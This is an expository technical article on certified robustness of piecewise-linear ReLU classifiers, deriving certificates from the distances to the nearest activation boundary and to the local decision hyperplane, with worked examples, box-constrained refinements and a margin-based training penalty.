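# Certified robustness of piecewise-linear networks from two distances: to the decision boundary and to the nearest activation boundary

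## Piecewise-linear networks, their regions and what a certificate promises

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. Certified robustness is the study of proofs that this class stays the same under every sufficiently small change to the input. Such proofs matter because, after ordinary training, a change that a person can barely see can make the network misclassify an image, sometimes with high confidence. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example.

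The structure of networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) makes some of these proofs simple. A ReLU returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, $\sigma(t)=\max\{0,t\}$. A network that alternates affine maps with ReLUs computes a continuous, piecewise affine function. The input space divides into finitely many polytopes, and the network is a single affine map on each one. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) derived a robustness guarantee from an input's distance to the hyperplane where the local affine map changes class and its distance to the boundary of the polytope containing the input.

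### The robust radius and its bounds

Let $f:\mathbb{R}^d\to\mathbb{R}^K$ give the scores of $K$ classes, and let $c$ be the class with the highest score at $x$. The robust radius is the value of an optimization problem:

$$r(x)=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{s\neq c} f_s(x+\delta)\ \ge\ f_c(x+\delta),\quad x+\delta\in C.$$

The $p$-norm measures the size of a perturbation. For $p=\infty$ this is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate, for $p=2$ the Euclidean length, and for $p=1$ the sum of the absolute changes. The set $C$ contains the valid inputs, which for images is usually the box $[0,1]^d$. Removing the restriction to $C$ allows more perturbations and so cannot raise the minimum. A lower bound proved without the restriction therefore also holds with it. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) defines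 the same quantity geometrically, as the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, and calls it pointwise robustness.

The word "global" has two meanings in this literature. Croce and colleagues call a solution globally optimal when it is the smallest adversarial perturbation of one input over the whole input space, and this is the sense that matters for $r(x)$. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, uses "global" for a property that holds at every input. For classification this property almost never holds, since inputs close to a decision boundary have a radius close to zero. Wurm points out that a classifier could have it only if the two classes were separated everywhere by a strip of some width in which both classes count as correct, and ordinary training does not produce such functions.

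An attack is a search for an adversarial example. If it finds one at distance $\bar r$ from the input, then $r(x)\le\bar r$. If it fails, an adversarial example may still exist, because a better search might have found one. A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example lies within some distance $\underline r$ of the input, so $\underline r\le r(x)$. It holds against all attacks, including those not yet invented. We cannot tell from either bound alone how far it is from $r(x)$.

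Croce and colleagues measured the gap for one attack by comparing its results with exact radii. They used a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained on images of German traffic signs with a penalty that favours such certificates, and obtained the exact 2-norm radius for 12,596 of 12,630 test images. The Carlini-Wagner attack, then considered state of the art, generally came close, but its perturbations were at least 10% longer than necessary for 2,330 images and at least 20% longer for 1,145. The largest excess was 235%. The comparison covers a single network of an unusually favourable kind, so the percentages may not carry over to others, but it shows that a strong attack can badly overestimate the radius at individual inputs.

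Robustness over a whole test set is usually summarized by the robust test error at a threshold $\epsilon$, which is the share of test inputs for which some perturbation of norm at most $\epsilon$ produces a wrong class. This includes inputs that the network already misclassifies, since $\delta=0$ is allowed. The share of inputs on which an attack succeeds, including misclassified inputs, is a lower bound on the robust test error. The share without a proof that the class is correct and constant for all such perturbations is an upper bound. These roles are reversed for the norm of the smallest adversarial perturbation of a single input, where attacks give upper bounds and proofs give lower bounds.

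The lower and upper bounds on robust error can be far apart. Croce and colleagues used adversarial examples to train a convolutional network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its ordinary test error was 0.82%. For perturbations of up to 0.1 in the $\infty$-norm, the lower bound on its robust error was 3.0% and the upper bound was 100%. Attacks almost always failed, but the verifiers could not certify any of the 1,000 test images. We cannot tell from these bounds whether the network is robust but hard to certify, or whether the attacks were too weak.

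### Why the exact radius is hard to compute

Computing $r(x)$ exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for every network and input in time polynomial in the size of the network. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Wurm shows that deciding robustness itself, meaning whether all inputs within $\infty$-norm distance $\epsilon$ of a given point receive the same class, is co-NP-complete. A method that computed $r(x)$ could decide this by comparing $r(x)$ with $\epsilon$.

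Depth is not the cause. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that verification is already coNP-hard for one hidden layer and one output, over any set of inputs that contains an open set. A ball of positive radius is such a set in every $p$-norm, and the single output can stand for the difference between two class scores. Their reduction starts from a graph with positive and negative edge weights $w_{ij}$ and builds the network

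$$\phi(x)=\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\big(\sigma(x_i-x_j)+\sigma(x_j-x_i)\big).$$

If $x_i=1$ for the vertices in a set $S$ and $x_i=0$ for the rest, then $\phi(x)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave $S$. The network's output is positive for some input exactly when the graph has a cut of positive weight, and deciding whether such a cut exists is NP-complete.

Approximating the radius $r$ is also hard. Weng and colleagues, in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), measure the quality of a certified radius $\underline r$ by the ratio $r/\underline r$. They show that for the 1-norm and a network of $n$ neurons, no polynomial-time program can guarantee a ratio of $(1-o(1))\ln n$ unless P = NP. So every fast certificate must be loose on some network, by a factor that grows with the network's size. These are all worst-case results, and they do not rule out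 a fast and exact answer at a particular input, as the traffic-sign network shows.

Wurm's proof also shows that the difficulty lies in finding which ReLUs are on and which are off at some adversarial example for $x$. A list of these states is enough to show that the network is not robust at $x$. Once the list is fixed, every remaining condition is a linear inequality (for the 1-norm and the $\infty$-norm), and linear programming can check these conditions in polynomial time. But $N$ hidden units allow up to $2^N$ lists. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) restates this bound for safety proofs about control systems.

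### One affine map for each activation pattern

The list of which units are on and which are off at an input is its activation pattern. Let the network have $L$ hidden layers, with weights $W^{(l)}$ and biases $b^{(l)}$ for $l=1,\dots,L+1$, and let $f^{(l)}(x)$ be the vector of inputs to the ReLUs of layer $l$. The last layer has no ReLUs, so $f^{(L+1)}=f$ is the vector of class scores. Let $\Sigma^{(l)}$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $l$ that is on at $x$ and a 0 for each unit that is off. At $x$, applying the ReLUs of layer $l$ is the same as multiplying by $\Sigma^{(l)}$, and the layers collapse one after another:

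$$V^{(1)}=W^{(1)},\qquad a^{(1)}=b^{(1)},$$
$$V^{(l)}=W^{(l)}\Sigma^{(l-1)}V^{(l-1)},\qquad a^{(l)}=W^{(l)}\Sigma^{(l-1)}a^{(l-1)}+b^{(l)}\qquad(l=2,\dots,L+1).$$

For every input $z$ with the same activation pattern as $x$, $f^{(l)}(z)=V^{(l)}z+a^{(l)}$. Croce and colleagues say that computing $V^{(l)}$ and $a^{(l)}$ adds a small overhead to evaluating the network, although the recursion carries a matrix with $d$ columns where an ordinary evaluation carries one vector.

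The same matrices describe the set on which the affine map is valid. Let $s_i^{(l)}$ be $+1$ if unit $i$ of layer $l$ is on at $x$ and $-1$ if it is off. The activation region of $x$ is

$$Q(x)=\bigcap_{l=1}^{L}\ \bigcap_{i=1}^{n_l}\Big\{z:\ s_i^{(l)}\big(\langle V_i^{(l)},z\rangle+a_i^{(l)}\big)\ge 0\Big\},$$

where $V_i^{(l)}$ is row $i$ of $V^{(l)}$ and $n_l$ the number of units in layer $l$. There is one half-space for each hidden unit. The argument for this goes layer by layer. The first-layer inequalities keep each first-layer unit in its state. Given those states, the inputs to the second layer are the affine functions $V^{(2)}z+a^{(2)}$, so the next inequalities keep the second layer in its state, and so on upwards. As an intersection of half-spaces the region is convex. It may be unbounded, in which case "polytope" is a loose but common name for it.

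*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) includes a small network that illustrates the recursion. It has two inputs $u$ and $v$ and no biases. The first hidden layer computes $h_1=\sigma(u)$, $h_2=\sigma(v)$ and $h_3=\sigma(-v)$. The second computes $\sigma(-h_1+h_2-h_3)$, $\sigma(h_2)$ and $\sigma(h_3)$, and the output is the first of these minus the second plus the third. At the point $(1,3)$, the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off, so the rows of $V^{(2)}$ are $(-1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. The half-spaces reduce to $u\ge0$ and $v\ge u$, and on that wedge the output is $(-u+v)-v=-u$. The wedge has only two edges, although the network has six units, because the other half-spaces follow from these two and the unit whose row is zero imposes no condition.

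A row $V_i^{(l)}$ of a deeper layer is valid only while the states of the earlier layers stay fixed. For example, the unit $\sigma(-h_1+h_2-h_3)$ switches along the line $v=u$ when $u>0$, but along $v=0$ when $u<0$, because $h_1$ is then off. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such sets "bent hyperplanes" and show that, for almost all weights and biases, they can bend only where they meet the switching set of a unit in an earlier layer.

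### Activation regions and linear regions

A network can compute the same affine function on both sides of an activation boundary. In the network above, when $v<0$, the unit $h_1$ switches on as $u$ increases through 0. But $h_1$ feeds only the unit $\sigma(-h_1+h_2-h_3)$, which is off on both sides, so the output remains $-v$. The two sides are different activation regions inside one linear region, a connected set on which the network is a single affine function. Wurm gives a shorter example, a network with two units that computes $\sigma(t)-\sigma(-t)=t$ for every $t$. It has an activation boundary at zero, but the function it computes has no kink.

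For one hidden layer Stargalla and colleagues state exactly when this cancellation happens. Collect the units that switch along the same hyperplane $g(x)=0$, write the input to unit $i$ as $c_i\,g(x)$, and let $\alpha_i$ be its output weight. The hyperplane leaves no kink in the output if and only if

$$\sum_{c_i>0}\alpha_i c_i=\sum_{c_i<0}\alpha_i c_i.$$

In Wurm's example both sides equal 1. Hanin and Rolnick note that in deeper networks a whole layer of units may be off, and many activation regions then merge into one linear region. They also prove that for generic weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are usually similar.

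Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use, and their small network has seven, five, four or three regions depending on the definition. The count of seven includes activation patterns that occur only on a line or at a point. Certificates use the five full-dimensional activation regions, with their boundaries included. Croce and colleagues call their polytopes linear regions, but the set $Q(x)$ that they compute is an activation region. The nearest activation boundary is never farther away than the edge of the surrounding linear region. A proof that stops at that boundary may therefore stop too early, at a line where the scores follow the same affine function on both sides.

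### The distance to a hyperplane

Activation boundaries and the decision boundaries of an affine map are both pieces of hyperplanes, so a single formula measures the distance to either. Take a hyperplane $H=\{z:\langle w,z\rangle+b=0\}$ with $w\ne0$, and let $x+\delta$ be a point on it. Then $\langle w,\delta\rangle=-(\langle w,x\rangle+b)$. Hölder's inequality states that $|\langle w,\delta\rangle|\le\|w\|_q\|\delta\|_p$, where $q$ satisfies $1/p+1/q=1$. The $q$-norm is the dual norm of the $p$-norm. Dividing by $\|w\|_q$ gives

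$$\|\delta\|_p\ \ge\ \frac{|\langle w,x\rangle+b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

Some $\delta$ attains this bound, so the bound is the exact distance. For $1<p<\infty$, the entries of that $\delta$ are proportional to $\operatorname{sign}(w_i)|w_i|^{q-1}$. For $p=\infty$, every coordinate moves by the same amount, in a direction determined by the sign of $w_i$. For $p=1$, only one coordinate changes, and it is a coordinate with the largest $|w_i|$.

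The choice of norm changes the distance considerably. From the point $(1,3)$ to the line $-u+v=0$, the numerator is 2 and $w=(-1,1)$. The distance is $2/2=1$ in the $\infty$-norm, whose dual is the 1-norm. It is $2/\sqrt2\approx1.41$ in the 2-norm, which is its own dual, and $2/1=2$ in the 1-norm, whose dual is the $\infty$-norm.

For a linear classifier $f(x)=Wx+b$, where $w_s$ is row $s$ of $W$, the formula gives the robust radius exactly. Class $s$ ties with the current class $c$ on the hyperplane where $\langle w_c-w_s,z\rangle+b_c-b_s=0$. The class can change as soon as any one rival catches up, so the radius is the distance to the nearest of these $K-1$ hyperplanes:

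$$r(x)=\min_{s\ne c}\ \frac{f_c(x)-f_s(x)}{\|w_c-w_s\|_q}.$$

The numerator is class $c$'s lead in score at $x$, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a perturbation can reduce that lead. The closed form assumes that inputs can lie anywhere in $\mathbb{R}^d$. If they must stay inside a box, the radius is instead the solution of a simple convex optimization problem. A ReLU network agrees with the linear classifier $V^{(L+1)}z+a^{(L+1)}$ on $Q(x)$, but if the radius from the formula extends beyond that region, it may be larger or smaller than the network's true radius.

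## The two distances and the radius they certify

The linear classifier's formula is reliable for a ReLU network only inside the activation region $Q(x)$, so a certificate needs two distances. The region distance $d_B(x)$ is how far $x$ is from the boundary of $Q(x)$. The margin distance $d_D(x)$ is how far $x$ is from the nearest point where the local affine map changes class.

### The region distance

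The region distance is the distance to the nearest of the hyperplanes that bound the region's half-spaces:

$$d_B(x)=\min_{l=1,\dots,L}\ \min_{j=1,\dots,n_l}\ \frac{\big|\langle V_j^{(l)},x\rangle+a_j^{(l)}\big|}{\|V_j^{(l)}\|_q}.$$

The numerator is $|f_j^{(l)}(x)|$, the absolute value of the input to unit $j$ of layer $l$, which a forward pass already computes. The denominator is the dual norm of that input's gradient with respect to $x$. A unit is close to switching if its input is near zero or changes quickly as $x$ moves. A unit whose row $V_j^{(l)}$ is zero cannot switch anywhere in the region, so its distance counts as infinite.

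Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, independently derived the same 2-norm expression for another purpose. They wanted to know how far from an input the network's derivative stays constant, because many explanations of a network's predictions rely on its derivative at the input.

The denominator uses $V_j^{(l)}$ rather than the unit's own weights $W_j^{(l)}$. Dividing by the norm of $W_j^{(l)}$ would give a distance in the space of the previous layer's outputs, and the earlier layers may enlarge or shrink an input perturbation before it reaches that space. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses these layerwise distances. It bounds how far an input perturbation of size at most $\delta$ can move the input to layer $\ell$ by $(1+\alpha)^{\ell-1}\delta$, and gives conditions under which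 every unit's hyperplane is farther away than this bound in every layer. Using $V^{(l)}$ makes such a bound unnecessary, because $V^{(l)}$ contains the exact effect of the earlier layers for the current activation pattern.

Some hyperplanes on the list may not border the region. In the small network of the previous section, the region of the point $(1,3)$ was the wedge $u\ge0$, $v\ge u$. The line $v=0$ is on the list for that region and is at distance 3 from the point in the 2-norm, but it touches the wedge only at the origin, which is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ away. In general, the distance to a hyperplane is a lower bound on the distance to any part of it that borders the region.

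The smallest distance on the list is still exact, as Jordan and colleagues point out. Let $\rho$ be that distance and let $z$ be a point of the nearest hyperplane at distance $\rho$ from $x$. The open ball of radius $\rho$ around $x$ meets none of the hyperplanes, so every inequality that defines $Q(x)$ holds throughout the ball and, by continuity, at $z$. Since $z$ is in the region and on one of its bounding hyperplanes, it is a boundary point. In the wedge, the nearest line is $u=0$, at distance 1, and its nearest point $(0,3)$ lies on an edge. When the norm's ball has corners, as in the 1-norm and the $\infty$-norm, a superfluous hyperplane can tie for the minimum by touching the region at a corner of the ball, but the distance is still correct.

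Jordan and colleagues derive the formula by finding the largest ball centred at $x$ that fits inside a polytope. A ball of radius $t$ lies in the half-space $\langle a_i,z\rangle\le b_i$ exactly when $t\|a_i\|_q\le b_i-\langle a_i,x\rangle$, so the largest possible $t$ is the minimum over $i$ of $(b_i-\langle a_i,x\rangle)/\|a_i\|_q$. If the centre were not fixed, finding the largest ball would in general require a linear program.

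The dual norm also avoids checking exponentially many corners. A convex region contains a 1-norm or $\infty$-norm ball if and only if it contains the ball's corners. Lee and colleagues check the $2d$ corners of the 1-norm ball directly, but the $\infty$-norm ball has $2^d$ corners, and they call that case intractable. The formula for $d_B$ doesn't require listing the corners, because the signs of the entries of $V_j^{(l)}$ identify the worst corner for each half-space.

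### The margin distance

The margin distance is the linear classifier's radius, computed for the local affine map:

$$d_D(x)=\min_{s\neq c}\ \frac{f_c(x)-f_s(x)}{\big\|V_c^{(L+1)}-V_s^{(L+1)}\big\|_q}.$$

If the rows for $c$ and $s$ are equal, the score of class $s$ never reaches that of $c$ under the local map, so the distance for $s$ is infinite. The decision hyperplanes in this formula extend beyond $Q(x)$, where they may not match any decision boundary of the network.

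The perturbation that attains the minimum is also a natural attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, makes this connection for linear classifiers, where the same norm duality determines both the distance to the decision boundary and the direction of first-order, gradient-based attacks. In a ReLU network, one more evaluation shows whether the attack worked.

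### The theorem

Croce and colleagues combine the two distances. For every $p\ge1$,

$$r(x)\ \ge\ \min\{d_B(x),\,d_D(x)\},\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(x)=d_D(x)\ \text{ if }\ d_D(x)\le d_B(x).$$

The proof of the lower bound follows a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p<\min\{d_B(x),d_D(x)\}$. Because $\|\delta\|_p<d_B(x)$, the point $x+\delta$ is still in $Q(x)$ and the affine formula holds there. For every rival class $s$, Hölder's inequality then gives

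$$f_c(x+\delta)-f_s(x+\delta)=f_c(x)-f_s(x)+\big\langle V_c^{(L+1)}-V_s^{(L+1)},\delta\big\rangle$$
$$\ge\ f_c(x)-f_s(x)-\big\|V_c^{(L+1)}-V_s^{(L+1)}\big\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p\ >\ 0.$$

The last step uses $\|\delta\|_p<d_D(x)$. Class $c$ keeps its lead over every rival, so no perturbation this small changes the class.

To prove the equality, suppose $d_D(x)\le d_B(x)$, and let $\delta^*$ be the shortest perturbation that reaches the nearest decision hyperplane, so its norm is $d_D(x)$. The closed ball of radius $d_B(x)$ around $x$ lies in $Q(x)$, so $x+\delta^*$ does too. The network equals the affine map on $Q(x)$, so the affine map's tie at $x+\delta^*$ is also a tie in the network. The definition of the robust radius counts a tie as a change of class, so $r(x)\le d_D(x)$. Combined with the lower bound $r(x)\ge d_D(x)$, this gives $r(x)=d_D(x)$.

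The argument uses only the region $Q(x)$. A decision boundary in another region cannot be closer than $d_D(x)$, because it would have to lie inside a ball that $Q(x)$ contains completely. A local calculation can therefore settle a question about the whole input space, even though the general problem is NP-hard. If the ball extends beyond $Q(x)$, this argument no longer applies and the problem is hard again.

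*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) restates the theorem with $c$ as the correct class instead of the predicted one. The margin distance is then negative for a misclassified input, and the robust radius is set to zero. In this version, $r(x)\ge d_B(x)$ if $d_B(x)<d_D(x)$, and $r(x)=\max\{d_D(x),0\}$ if $|d_D(x)|\le d_B(x)$. These conditions omit misclassified inputs with $|d_D(x)|>d_B(x)$, but the radius is zero for those by definition.

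An older guarantee has nearly the same form. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved for continuously differentiable classifiers that the class cannot change within distance

$$\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{\min_{s\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_s(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|_p\le R}\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_s(y)\|_q},\ R\right\}.$$

They bound the steepest slope of the lead within a ball of radius $R$, divide the lead by that bound, and cap the result at $R$, because the bound may not hold outside the ball. A ReLU network is not differentiable at activation boundaries, but it is affine inside the ball of radius $d_B$, so the slope there is constant and the ratio is $d_D$. Choosing $R=d_B$ therefore gives $\min\{d_B,d_D\}$, the lower bound of Croce and colleagues. The distance $d_B$ appears in a statement about classes because it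 is the radius within which the slope is known without further work.

### One network at three inputs

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the possible outcomes. Let

$$g(x)=\sigma(x_1)+\sigma(x_2)-1$$

be the score of class A minus the score of class B, so that the network returns A where $g>0$ and B where $g<0$. Its activation boundaries are the two coordinate axes. Its decision boundary has three pieces: the segment from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, a vertical ray going down from $(1,0)$, and a horizontal ray going left from $(0,1)$. All distances below are in the 2-norm.

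| Input | Local formula for $g$ | $g$ | $d_B$ | $d_D$ | Certified radius | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,1)$ | $x_1+x_2-1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| $(2,\,0.5)$ | $x_1+x_2-1$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.061 | 0.5 | 1.118 |
| $(0.2,\,-0.1)$ | $x_1-1$ | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.636 |

At $(1,1)$ both units are on. Each axis is 1 away, so $d_B=1$, and the local decision line $x_1+x_2=1$ is $d_D=1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$ away. Since $d_D<d_B$, the robust radius is exactly $1/\sqrt2$, and the nearest point of the decision boundary is $(0.5,0.5)$. Reporting $d_B$ alone would be a mistake, since a ball of radius 1 around this input contains points of class B.

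At $(2,0.5)$ the region and the local formula are the same, but the axis $x_2=0$ is only 0.5 away. The nearest point of the extended decision line is $(1.25,-0.25)$, on the other side of that axis, where the second unit is off, so $g=0.25$ and the class is still A. The network's decision boundary bends at $(1,0)$, its nearest point to the input, at distance $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}\approx1.118$. The certified radius of 0.5 is sound but less than half the robust radius. A search that continues past the axis can close this gap.

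At $(0.2,-0.1)$ only the first unit is on. The local formula $g=x_1-1$ puts the decision line at $x_1=1$, so $d_D=0.8$. But the second unit switches on once $x_2$ has risen by 0.1, and from there $g$ increases with both coordinates. The nearest point of the actual decision boundary is $(0.65,0.35)$, at distance $0.9/\sqrt2\approx0.636$, so $d_D$ is not a valid certified radius. For example, the perturbation $(0.5,0.5)$ has length 0.707, less than 0.8, but it leads to $(0.7,0.4)$, where $g=0.1$ and the class changes to A. The theorem certifies a radius of 0.1, which methods that allow activation boundaries inside the ball can improve.

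Croce and Hein caution that $d_D$ is only an approximation when the nearest point of the decision hyperplane falls outside $Q(x)$, as it does for $x=(2,0.5)$. For $x=(0.2,-0.1)$, the nearest point is $(1,-0.1)$, which lies in $Q(x)$, and $g$ is zero there. So $d_D=0.8$ is a valid upper bound on the robust radius, but the radius is smaller because another region contains a nearer piece of the decision boundary. The theorem proves that $d_D$ is the radius only when the whole ball of radius $d_D$ lies in $Q(x)$, not just the nearest point.

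In both loose cases the nearest activation boundary is $x_2=0$, but the inputs lie on opposite sides of it, so crossing it changes the slope in opposite directions. A perturbation that crosses from $(2,0.5)$ switches the second unit off. The gradient norm of $g$ drops from $\sqrt2$ to 1, and the lead of class A shrinks more slowly than the local formula predicts. Crossing from $(0.2,-0.1)$ switches the unit on, the gradient norm rises from 1 to $\sqrt2$, and the other class comes closer. $d_B$ and $d_D$ can't distinguish these cases because both are computed entirely from the local map.

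Croce and colleagues call the margin distance "at least a good proxy" when it exceeds $d_B$, because its denominator estimates the local slope. It is 5% too small at $(2,0.5)$ and 26% too large at $(0.2,-0.1)$. At $(-1,-1)$, both units are off and $g$ is constant at $-1$, so the local map has no decision line and $d_D$ is infinite, although the robust radius is 2. A proxy with such errors may still be useful as a training signal, but it cannot certify a radius.

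### What a binding region distance means

When $d_D$ is the smaller of the two distances, the certified ball extends to the decision boundary. When $d_B$ is smaller, the ball stops at the nearest activation boundary, beyond which the affine formula may no longer hold, so its radius is only a lower bound on the distance to another class.

In the same network, $(2,0.01)$ and $(1.02,0.01)$ both have a certified radius of 0.01, because both lie 0.01 above the axis. The robust radius is just over 1 at the first input and about 0.022 at the second. An input exactly on an activation boundary has a region distance of zero whichever of its possible activation patterns one chooses, as Lee and colleagues note. The certified radius at $(2,0)$ is therefore zero, even though the nearest point of class B is one unit away.

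When $d_D$ is the smaller of the two distances, the certified radius is exact and comes with a smallest adversarial perturbation. Otherwise the radius is only a lower bound, and a small value does not by itself show that the network is fragile. The calculation already produces both distances, so checking which is smaller takes no extra computation. How often each case occurs depends heavily on how the network was trained.

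A large region distance does not show that all nearby inputs share a class, because a decision boundary can cross a linear region. Lee and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits to have large linear regions, which lowered its accuracy by one percentage point, and found visually similar digits such as 1 and 7 in the same region. The network had the same derivative at both, as they had intended. They stress that gradient stability differs from robustness to adversarial examples, since a gradient can be both stable and large.

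### The cost of the two distances

One pass through the network gives every $V^{(l)}$ and $a^{(l)}$. The calculation then needs one distance for each of the $N$ hidden units and one for each of the $K-1$ rival classes, which makes 1,033 distances for a network with 1,024 hidden units and ten classes. Each distance requires one inner product, already computed during the pass, and the dual norm of a vector with $d$ entries. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of activation regions.

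Even one pass can require a lot of computation, because it carries the gradient of every hidden unit. Lee and colleagues compute these gradients without backpropagation. They fix the activation pattern at $x$, which makes the network affine, and feed it the zero vector and the $d$ standard basis vectors. The $i$-th entry of a unit's gradient is its response to the $i$-th basis vector minus its response to the zero vector. All $d+1$ inputs can go through the network in parallel.

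They timed training steps on a four-layer network for 784-pixel images of digits. An ordinary step took 1.3 milliseconds. A step that used the gradients of all units took 312 milliseconds with backpropagation and 27 milliseconds with their method, which is still about 20 times slower than the ordinary step. These are training times, but issuing a certificate also requires the gradients of all units, which are the slow part. For colour images of $299\times299$ pixels, with about 270,000 input values, they judged the region distance too demanding to compute without a cluster of GPUs and measured the stability of gradients by sampling instead. The "small overhead" that Croce and colleagues mention is therefore a fair description only for small inputs, or in comparison with something slower than one evaluation of the network.

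Croce and colleagues took a total of 1,701 seconds to compute the lower bounds and exact radii for their traffic-sign network. The Carlini-Wagner attack took 16,327 seconds and was less accurate.

### Valid inputs in a box

The formulas so far let a perturbation lead anywhere in $\mathbb{R}^d$. Pixel values must stay in $[0,1]$, and the nearest point of a hyperplane often violates this. The certificate remains valid, but it is smaller than it needs to be. To use the restriction, one replaces each distance to a hyperplane with the distance to its valid part:

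$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,x+\delta\rangle+b=0,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

The theorem still holds with the new distances. The box is convex, so the straight path from $x$ to any valid point stays valid. If that path leaves the region or reaches a decision hyperplane of the local map, it does so at a valid point, which is included when computing the new distances.

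This problem is convex but has no closed-form solution. Croce and colleagues note that its dual, the equivalent problem in terms of prices for the constraints, has a single variable. For the 2-norm the reason is easy to see. Let $m=\langle w,x\rangle+b$, and attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the one equation $\langle w,\delta\rangle=-m$. For a fixed $\lambda$ the problem splits into separate problems for the coordinates, with the solution

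$$\delta_i(\lambda)=\min\{\max\{-\lambda w_i,\,-x_i\},\,1-x_i\}.$$

Each coordinate moves in proportion to its weight until it reaches the edge of the box, then stays there. As $\lambda$ increases, $\langle w,\delta(\lambda)\rangle$ never increases, so we only need to find the $\lambda$ at which it equals $-m$. Its slope changes only when a coordinate reaches the edge. Sorting the values of $\lambda$ at which this happens gives an exact solution in $O(d\log d)$ steps, the running time Hein and Andriushchenko state for their box-constrained algorithms.

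The procedures for the 1-norm and the $\infty$-norm are equally simple. In the 1-norm, the coordinate with the largest $|w_i|$ moves first. When it reaches the edge of the box, the coordinate with the next largest $|w_i|$ moves. In the $\infty$-norm, all coordinates move by the same amount, except those that have reached the edge.

Solving such a problem for every hidden unit would be slow, so Croce and colleagues sort the problems and typically solve only a very small fraction of them. They first compute all the unrestricted distances from the closed formula. Each is a lower bound on its box-constrained counterpart. They then solve the box-constrained problems in increasing order of unrestricted distance, and stop once the smallest box-constrained distance found is below the next unrestricted distance. For example, suppose the unrestricted distances are 0.10, 0.14, 0.30 and larger values,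 and the first two box-constrained distances are 0.17 and 0.16. They can stop after these two problems with a minimum of 0.16, because every remaining box-constrained distance is at least 0.30.

Jordan and colleagues give a test for whether a hyperplane misses the box, which takes time linear in $d$. Over the box, $\langle w,z\rangle+b$ is smallest when each coordinate is at its lower limit where $w_i$ is positive and at its upper limit where $w_i$ is negative, and it is largest with the opposite choices. If zero does not lie between these two values, no valid input lies on the hyperplane, so its distance is infinite.

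Croce and colleagues report that the box constraints raise their lower bounds by 20% on average. The constraints can also turn a lower bound into an exact radius by raising $d_B$ above $d_D$. For example, take the input $(2,0.5)$ of the two-unit network and suppose the valid inputs are those in $[0.1,3]^2$. The activation boundaries are the two axes, and neither meets this box, so the local formula holds for every valid input. The nearest valid point on the line $x_1+x_2=1$ is $(0.9,0.1)$. The robust radius over valid inputs is therefore exactly $\sqrt{1.1^2+0.4^2}\approx1.170$, compared with the unrestricted certificate of 0.5.

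## Training a network to push both kinds of boundary away

After ordinary training, activation boundaries lie so close to the data that the theorem certifies almost nothing. In an ordinary four-layer network for handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues measured a median region distance of 0.0006 in the 2-norm. But $d_B$ and $d_D$ are functions of the weights, with gradients almost everywhere, so training can increase them. Croce and colleagues do this by adding a penalty, the maximum margin regularizer (MMR), to the training loss.

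### One penalty for each distance

For a training input $x$ with correct class $y$, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{MMR}(x)=\max\Big\{0,\,1-\frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big\}+\max\Big\{0,\,1-\frac{\bar d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big\}.$$

Here $\bar d_D$ is the signed margin distance, computed with the correct class $y$ in place of the predicted one, so it is negative if the network misclassifies $x$. The thresholds $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ are positive distances. The region penalty is 1 when $x$ lies on an activation boundary, falls linearly with distance from the nearest one, and is zero at distances of $\gamma_B$ or more. The margin penalty depends in the same way on the distance to the nearest decision hyperplane of the local map, with threshold $\gamma_D$, except that it exceeds 1 for a misclassified input. With an unsigned distance, the margin penalty would fall as a misclassified input moved deeper into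 the wrong class.

The two-unit network from the previous section illustrates both penalties, with each threshold set to 1. At $(1,1)$, where the correct class is A, the region penalty is 0 and the margin penalty is $1-0.707=0.293$. At $(2,0.5)$, also in class A, the region penalty is 0.5 and the margin penalty is 0. At $(0.2,-0.1)$, the region penalty is 0.9. The margin penalty is 0.2 if the network's prediction, B, is correct, and 1.8 if the correct class is A.

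The whole penalty at $(2,0.5)$ comes from the axis $x_2=0$, although the robust radius there is already 1.118, above both thresholds. Moving the axis away makes the radius easier to prove but does not necessarily make it larger. At $(0.2,-0.1)$, the margin distance is 0.8, but the robust radius is only 0.636. With $\gamma_D=0.7$ and correct class B, the margin penalty would be zero even though a perturbation shorter than 0.7 changes the class. The margin distance cannot overstate the robust radius when $d_B$ is at least as large as $d_D$, so the region penalty also makes the margin penalty more accurate.

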